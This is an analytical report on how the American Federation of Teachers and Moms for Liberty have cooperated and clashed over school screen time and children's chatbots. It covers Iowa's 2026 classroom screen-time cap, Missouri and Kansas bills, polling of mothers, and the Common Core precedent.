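Accuracy is a bigger worry. If each board meets once a month, the system has to read more than 150,000 agendas a year. Misreading even 1 percent would mean about 1,500 mistakes, and some could send angry parents to a meeting about a proposal that did not exist. Checking alerts against the published agenda is a useful safeguard if members do it. The group could also have a person check each alert before sending it, as it asks teachers to do with AI-generated lessons in its model policy, but that would be expensive at this scale.

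### What the ties suggest about sincerity

One useful test of each group's independence is whether it takes positions its allies dislike, and the AFT does. In January 2026, according to Cherkin and Champney, it signed a letter to senators that distinguished the careful use of technology in schools from unsupervised entertainment at home. Four months later, it announced its plan to restrict student-facing AI and tax large technology companies. If the companies' money had bought the union's support, its position should have softened after the money arrived, but it hardened.

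The AFT's position on chatbots is a weaker test of its funders' influence. Its ban for teenagers covers only companion chatbots, which are not the main business of any of the Academy's three funders, and it leaves those companies a large market in middle and high schools. The evidence against companion chatbots is stronger than the evidence against other chatbots, so the ban's narrow scope does not show that the funders influenced the plan. But it means the union has not yet had to choose between protecting children from a chatbot and keeping a funder. A dispute with OpenAI over signing the standard could force that choice.

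The corresponding test for Moms for Liberty is whether it will oppose the White House when the administration's plans conflict with parental consent. Its speech to the task force suggests that it might, but it has said nothing about overriding state laws, which suggests that it might not. Even if it doesn't, Descovich may sincerely believe that chatbots are dangerous, since a group can hold a view and still choose not to press it against an ally.

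The AFT's ties look worse partly because more of them are public. Anyone can read the union's contract with Microsoft, including its 60-day exit clause. Moms for Liberty can keep its donors' names private, so the public might never know if a technology company were giving it money.

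## Have the two sides worked together, and why would opponents do so?

Moms for Liberty members and a state teachers' union supported the same bill in Iowa in 2026, and its main provisions became law. But the union belongs to the NEA, not the AFT, and the bill limited screen time in elementary schools without mentioning chatbots. Bills in Missouri and Kansas were also about devices, and the teachers' unions known to have taken sides on them are NEA affiliates. The two sides can evidently cooperate in a state legislature, but none of these cases involved the alliance on chatbots that Weingarten described.

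### The Iowa bill

Republican Samantha Fett and Democrat Heather Matson of Ankeny wrote the Iowa bill together. Fett became a legislator after helping to found the Moms for Liberty chapter in Warren County. In *Moms for Liberty at the Capitol and more*, a post on the group's website, she credited local members with shaping her path into politics. The original text of the bill, *House File 2451*, covered limits on digital instruction, school technology policies, and programs that give every student a device.

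The sponsors had different but compatible reasons, and nobody had to give up a principle to support the bill. *Lawmakers may limit screen time in elementary school classrooms* (Hanson, 2026) reported that Fett said young children learned better without the technology and praised handwriting and cursive. Matson wanted to put "human connection back at the center of learning." Melissa Peterson, a lobbyist for the Iowa State Education Association (ISEA), the state's NEA affiliate, said that time with teachers and classmates taught children critical life skills. She also liked that the bill stopped at fifth grade.

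Moms for Liberty was involved mainly through Fett's office. NBC News reported that Teri Patrick, education chair of the group's Polk County chapter, was also Fett's legislative aide. After the House approved the screen limits in March, Moms for Liberty called the vote a bipartisan win and posted a clip on Facebook praising Matson. This was a change in tone for a group that had spent years attacking Democrats over schools.

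The union was friendly but wary. Peterson told NBC that Moms for Liberty was welcome at the table "if they want to use their powers for good." Descovich's message to the union was "Welcome to the fight." Each side treated the other as the newcomer. NBC described two groups supporting the same bill in Iowa, which takes much less trust than running a campaign together.

### How it became law

The bill never got its own final vote. On March 3, Republicans added its main provisions to a large health bill from Governor Kim Reynolds. Matson was one of two members who asked for a recorded vote on the amendment, which passed 93 to 2, according to the Iowa House's *House Journal* (2026). Minutes later, the House passed the health bill 65 to 30. Fett voted for it, and Matson voted against it even though it included her proposal.

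Matson's vote makes sense given the bill's other provisions. The bill also restricted what families could buy with food assistance and let pharmacies sell ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, without a prescription. In Iowa Public Radio's *House passes Reynolds' bill to continue SNAP restrictions* (2026), Representative Austin Baeth, a Democrat and physician, warned that some people wrongly believed ivermectin could treat COVID and cancer. Another Democrat objected to a rule that would have made high school students join an activity in order to graduate.

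After further changes, the House passed the bill again in April, 61 to 31, and the Senate passed it 30 to 16 on a party-line vote. Only one House Republican voted with the Democrats, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Bill to continue SNAP restrictions and limit school screentime* (2026). Reynolds signed it on May 20.

The union did not endorse the final package. In a list of its positions dated May 4, ISEA (2026) supported the separate screen-time bill, which was still waiting for a vote, but was "undecided" on the health bill. That may not mean much, because the union was undecided on most bills on the list. Still, the union and Moms for Liberty agreed on the screen limits, but not necessarily on the law that contained them.

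The same list shows how narrow the agreement was. It names Fett as the manager of ten other bills. The union opposed five of them and supported only one, a seal to recognize students who excel in civics. One of the bills it opposed would have created a tax credit for children outside the public schools. Another dealt with teaching about "specific defined concepts", the term Iowa law uses for certain ideas about race and sex.

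It is hard to say whether the cooperation changed the outcome. Republicans passed the law without Democratic votes, so they did not need the union's help. The union's support may have made the proposal easier to add to the governor's bill, since it gave Democrats no reason to fight that part. But Stateline's *States move to limit classroom screen time* (2026) reports that Utah, Tennessee and Alabama also passed laws on children's screen time this year. Republicans control all three legislatures, which suggests that such laws can pass in conservative states with or without union support.

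### Screens, not chatbots

The Iowa law caps digital instruction from kindergarten through fifth grade at 60 minutes a day, about a sixth of the average Iowa school day. *HF 2676*, a guide for schools from the Iowa Department of Education, explains that the cap covers lessons, assignments and tests on laptops, tablets and instructional software. The guide does not mention chatbots, but an AI tutor would count toward the hour like any other program.

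Some AI use will not count toward the hour. The law exempts screening and progress tests that require a device, and the department gives the example of Amira, which uses AI to listen to children read aloud. A school could therefore use up the hour on ordinary software and still have a seven-year-old read to an AI program, as long as the program was assessing her. That rule is sensible if the worry is too much screen time, but it would not satisfy someone worried about AI.

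The law also exempts assistive technology and anything in a disabled student's education plan. This avoids most of the difficulty the AFT's plan would create for a second grader with dyslexia. Online schools, which had asked for an exemption in February, got one too.

NBC reported that the bill would let parents opt their children out of devices at school, but the department's guide describes only a right to "request" further reductions and does not explain whether a school may refuse. Before adopting or renewing a device program in any grade, school boards must also consider what data it collects and how well its filters work. That review would be a natural time to ask whether students could reach a companion app on a school laptop.

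Iowa lawmakers considered AI in schools separately. The union's list of bills includes three whose summaries mention AI, one of which would have required schools to adopt policies on how students and employees use it. The union was undecided on all three, so even in the state where it worked best with Moms for Liberty, their agreement about laptops had not led to a shared position on AI.

School screen time and children's chatbot use overlap. In a late 2025 survey of American mothers, 30 percent said their child was using AI on a school-issued device. Fewer hours on school laptops would mean fewer chances to use a chatbot there. But the cases that worry parents most involve long conversations outside lessons, often on a child's own phone, which a cap on classroom screen time would not address.

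### Missouri and Kansas

In Missouri, the union supported a milder bill that would have required every district to write a policy limiting screen time through fifth grade, but let each district set the limits. The Missouri House's summary of the bill, *HCS HBs 2230 & 2978*, lists the Missouri NEA among those who testified for it in person. It does not list Moms for Liberty, though it omits written testimony. NBC named Defending Education, another parents' group, as the conservative partner.

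The House passed the bill 143 to 10 on March 30, according to the union's *Legislative Update* (Fajen, 2026). The bill then stalled in the Senate and had not become law when the session ended in May. In the same session, the union opposed a parental rights bill because it would have let parents sue schools, according to *Final Legislative Update 2026* (Fajen, 2026). The House defeated that bill. The union was therefore willing to let districts restrict screens and tell parents about it, but not to give parents a new way to sue schools. The model bill in the Moms for Liberty toolkit would also expose schools to legal action, so the union would probably oppose a Missouri version too.

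The Kansas bill went much further, and the state's NEA affiliate opposed it. KCUR's *Kansas bill would limit students' screen time in class* (2026) reported that the bill would have banned laptops and tablets in class through fifth grade and limited them to an hour a day in middle school and 90 minutes in high school. Districts would also have had to buy printed textbooks without extra money from the state. NBC reported that the Kansas NEA opposed a total ban for elementary students, which was almost certainly this bill. The state's school boards' association also opposed it, arguing that districts should decide.

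Little is known about the Kansas union's reasons, but the cost and teachers' loss of discretion would both be understandable ones. The bill had a Senate hearing on March 3, and PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *Enacting the age-appropriate school device act*, lists it as failed.

Missouri's union liked a bill that left the details to districts, Iowa's accepted a firm cap with exceptions, and Kansas's rejected a ban. If the pattern holds for AI, unions would be most likely to support limits that leave teachers some discretion. The AFT has since proposed no screens through second grade, which is closer to the Kansas bill, so it can't assume that every state union will agree.

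### Partners on chatbots

On chatbots themselves, the AFT has sided with conservative groups other than Moms for Liberty. For example, both the AFT and Concerned Women for America support the CHATBOT Act. Moms for Liberty is not known to have supported the act or joined the Pro-Human AI Declaration or the Alliance for a Better Future.

The AFT can appear on a list with Concerned Women for America more easily than with Moms for Liberty, which built its membership largely by campaigning against teachers' unions. Concerned Women for America disagrees with the AFT about a great deal, but it did not build its membership that way. Some Moms for Liberty members would see a joint statement with Weingarten as a betrayal, and the AFT's members might be no happier about it.

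### Why opponents cooperate

John Rogers, an education policy professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NBC that earlier fights over books often became personal because activists accused particular teachers and librarians of grooming children. A campaign against ed tech directs the anger at companies and devices instead. In his view, this has a broader, populist appeal and "opens up space for other strange alliances."

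This explanation fits Iowa well. A teacher could support the 60-minute cap without accepting that she had done anything wrong, and several supporters of the bill presented teachers as victims of the screens. Deb Davis, a former school board member, told the subcommittee that teachers were spending more time monitoring devices. It also accounts for how quickly the goodwill can disappear. By August, Descovich was attacking the national unions again, over their politics rather than technology.

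Corey DeAngelis, a research fellow at the Heritage Foundation, told NBC that the issue was a chance for conservatives, particularly those who want public money to subsidize private education, to reach parents who had not supported right-leaning groups before. A parent who first meets Moms for Liberty at a hearing about laptops may be more willing to listen to the group about school choice.

That is a good reason for conservatives to cooperate and for unions to hesitate. The AFT believes that activists use cultural disputes to move money out of public schools, and DeAngelis describes something similar with a more popular issue. He doesn't speak for Moms for Liberty, so his remark doesn't show that the group has this plan. Fett probably does believe that children learn better with pencils, but a union lobbyist would be naive to ignore that she also managed the bill for a tax credit for education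 outside the public schools.

Weingarten's own explanation was more generous. She told NBC that she was glad Moms for Liberty had joined teachers on ed tech, and that it showed "we're not enemies," only people with "a difference on an issue or two." That greatly understates five years of arguments over school closures, books and the motives of teachers. But she had welcomed the group's help with school technology a few days before she spoke about chatbots in Washington, so her remark there was not a sudden change of heart.

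The unions also have something to gain. Criticism of AI from a teachers' union can sound like an attempt to protect jobs, but that charge is harder to make when the union's fiercest critics share the criticism. There is also some evidence that legislators respond to unusual alliances. The political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz found in 2020 that congressional committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters came from a wide range of interests, though this may be partly because such bills are less controversial to begin with.

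Scholars have also studied opponents who help each other without forming a coalition. In a 2014 article, *Rethinking Coalitions*, the sociologist Nancy Whittier examined feminist and conservative campaigns against pornography in the 1980s. Feminists argued that pornography harmed women, while conservatives were more concerned about morality. Whittier called this a "collaborative adversarial relationship", in which movements that remain opposed work toward some of the same goals.

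Her term describes the cooperation in Iowa better than "alliance" does, because each side kept its own reasons and neither had to defend the other to its members. It also helps explain why the two sides cooperated in a state capital. A lobbyist and a legislator who see each other every week can agree on one bill and oppose each other on the next five. National leaders speak to members and donors across the country who are drawn partly by the conflict itself.

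### What the polls show

Both groups also have an audience that is already worried. Count on Mothers, a research firm that aims to raise the profile of mothers' views, worked with researchers at the University of Chicago and University College London to survey 2,290 American mothers in October and November 2025. *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of them named unsafe or inappropriate content as a top concern about AI. Nearly half worried about its effect on learning and child development.

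About 30 percent of the mothers were conservative, 28 percent liberal and 40 percent moderate. The firm's report did not give separate results for each group, so readers cannot tell whether they were equally worried. But only 6 percent of all the mothers had few reservations about AI, which limits how much the groups could have differed. Even if those mothers were all in the conservative group, or all in the liberal group, about four-fifths of that group did not share their view.

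The mothers agreed much less about what schools should do. About a third were open to AI in schools with proper oversight and safety standards, while a fifth wanted schools to limit children's exposure. Many also thought their children would need AI skills for their careers. A politician could cite these results to support the Moms for Liberty toolkit, the AFT's plan or an ordinary school policy.

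Parents may agree more about data. In a June 2025 poll by PDK, an educators' association, nearly seven in ten parents opposed letting schools use AI software to store and analyze students' grades and other personal information. Moms for Liberty and the AFT both want strict limits on what companies do with such data. A privacy bill would therefore be a more promising joint project than a bill that had to choose between parental consent and age limits.

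### The Common Core precedent

Conservative activists and teachers have criticized the same education policy before. The Common Core, released in 2010, was a set of standards for what students should learn in reading and math. More than 40 states adopted it, partly because the Obama administration favored states with such standards in a competition for federal grants. Conservatives objected to what they saw as federal control of local schools. Many teachers were more concerned about the new tests, because states were starting to use the scores to judge teachers.

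The AFT supported the standards, but in 2013 Weingarten called for a moratorium on penalties based on the new tests. Some affiliates went further. In January 2014, New York State United Teachers withdrew its support for the standards as the state was applying them, and that May the Chicago Teachers Union voted to oppose them. Conservative legislators were meanwhile trying to repeal the standards for reasons that most of these teachers did not share.

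The critics achieved a good deal together. Indiana and Oklahoma dropped the Common Core standards in 2014. In New York, about a fifth of eligible students refused to take the state tests in 2015, and the state then suspended the use of those scores in judging teachers. That December, Congress barred the federal government from pressing states to adopt the standards. The critics did not need a joint organization, because each group could press the officials most likely to listen to it.

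They disagreed about what should come next. Many conservatives wanted local control and more school choice, while the unions wanted better-funded public schools and less testing. Because they had no shared replacement, they had little influence over what states did after repeal, and several states adopted new standards that closely resembled the old ones.

Moms for Liberty and the AFT could run into the same problem with chatbots, where it would matter more. The Common Core was a government program, so its opponents could win by persuading a legislature to drop it. A school board can likewise stop using an AI tutor. But companies will keep offering chatbots to children at home unless lawmakers write rules for them, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a parent's permission is enough for a child to use one.

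Iowa's law is a possible model for compromise. It sets a limit for every child and lets parents ask for a stricter one. A chatbot law could similarly set a minimum age for everyone and require parental consent above it. The AFT would have to accept that parents could refuse AI that a teacher had assigned, and Moms for Liberty would have to accept that parents could not consent for children below the minimum age.
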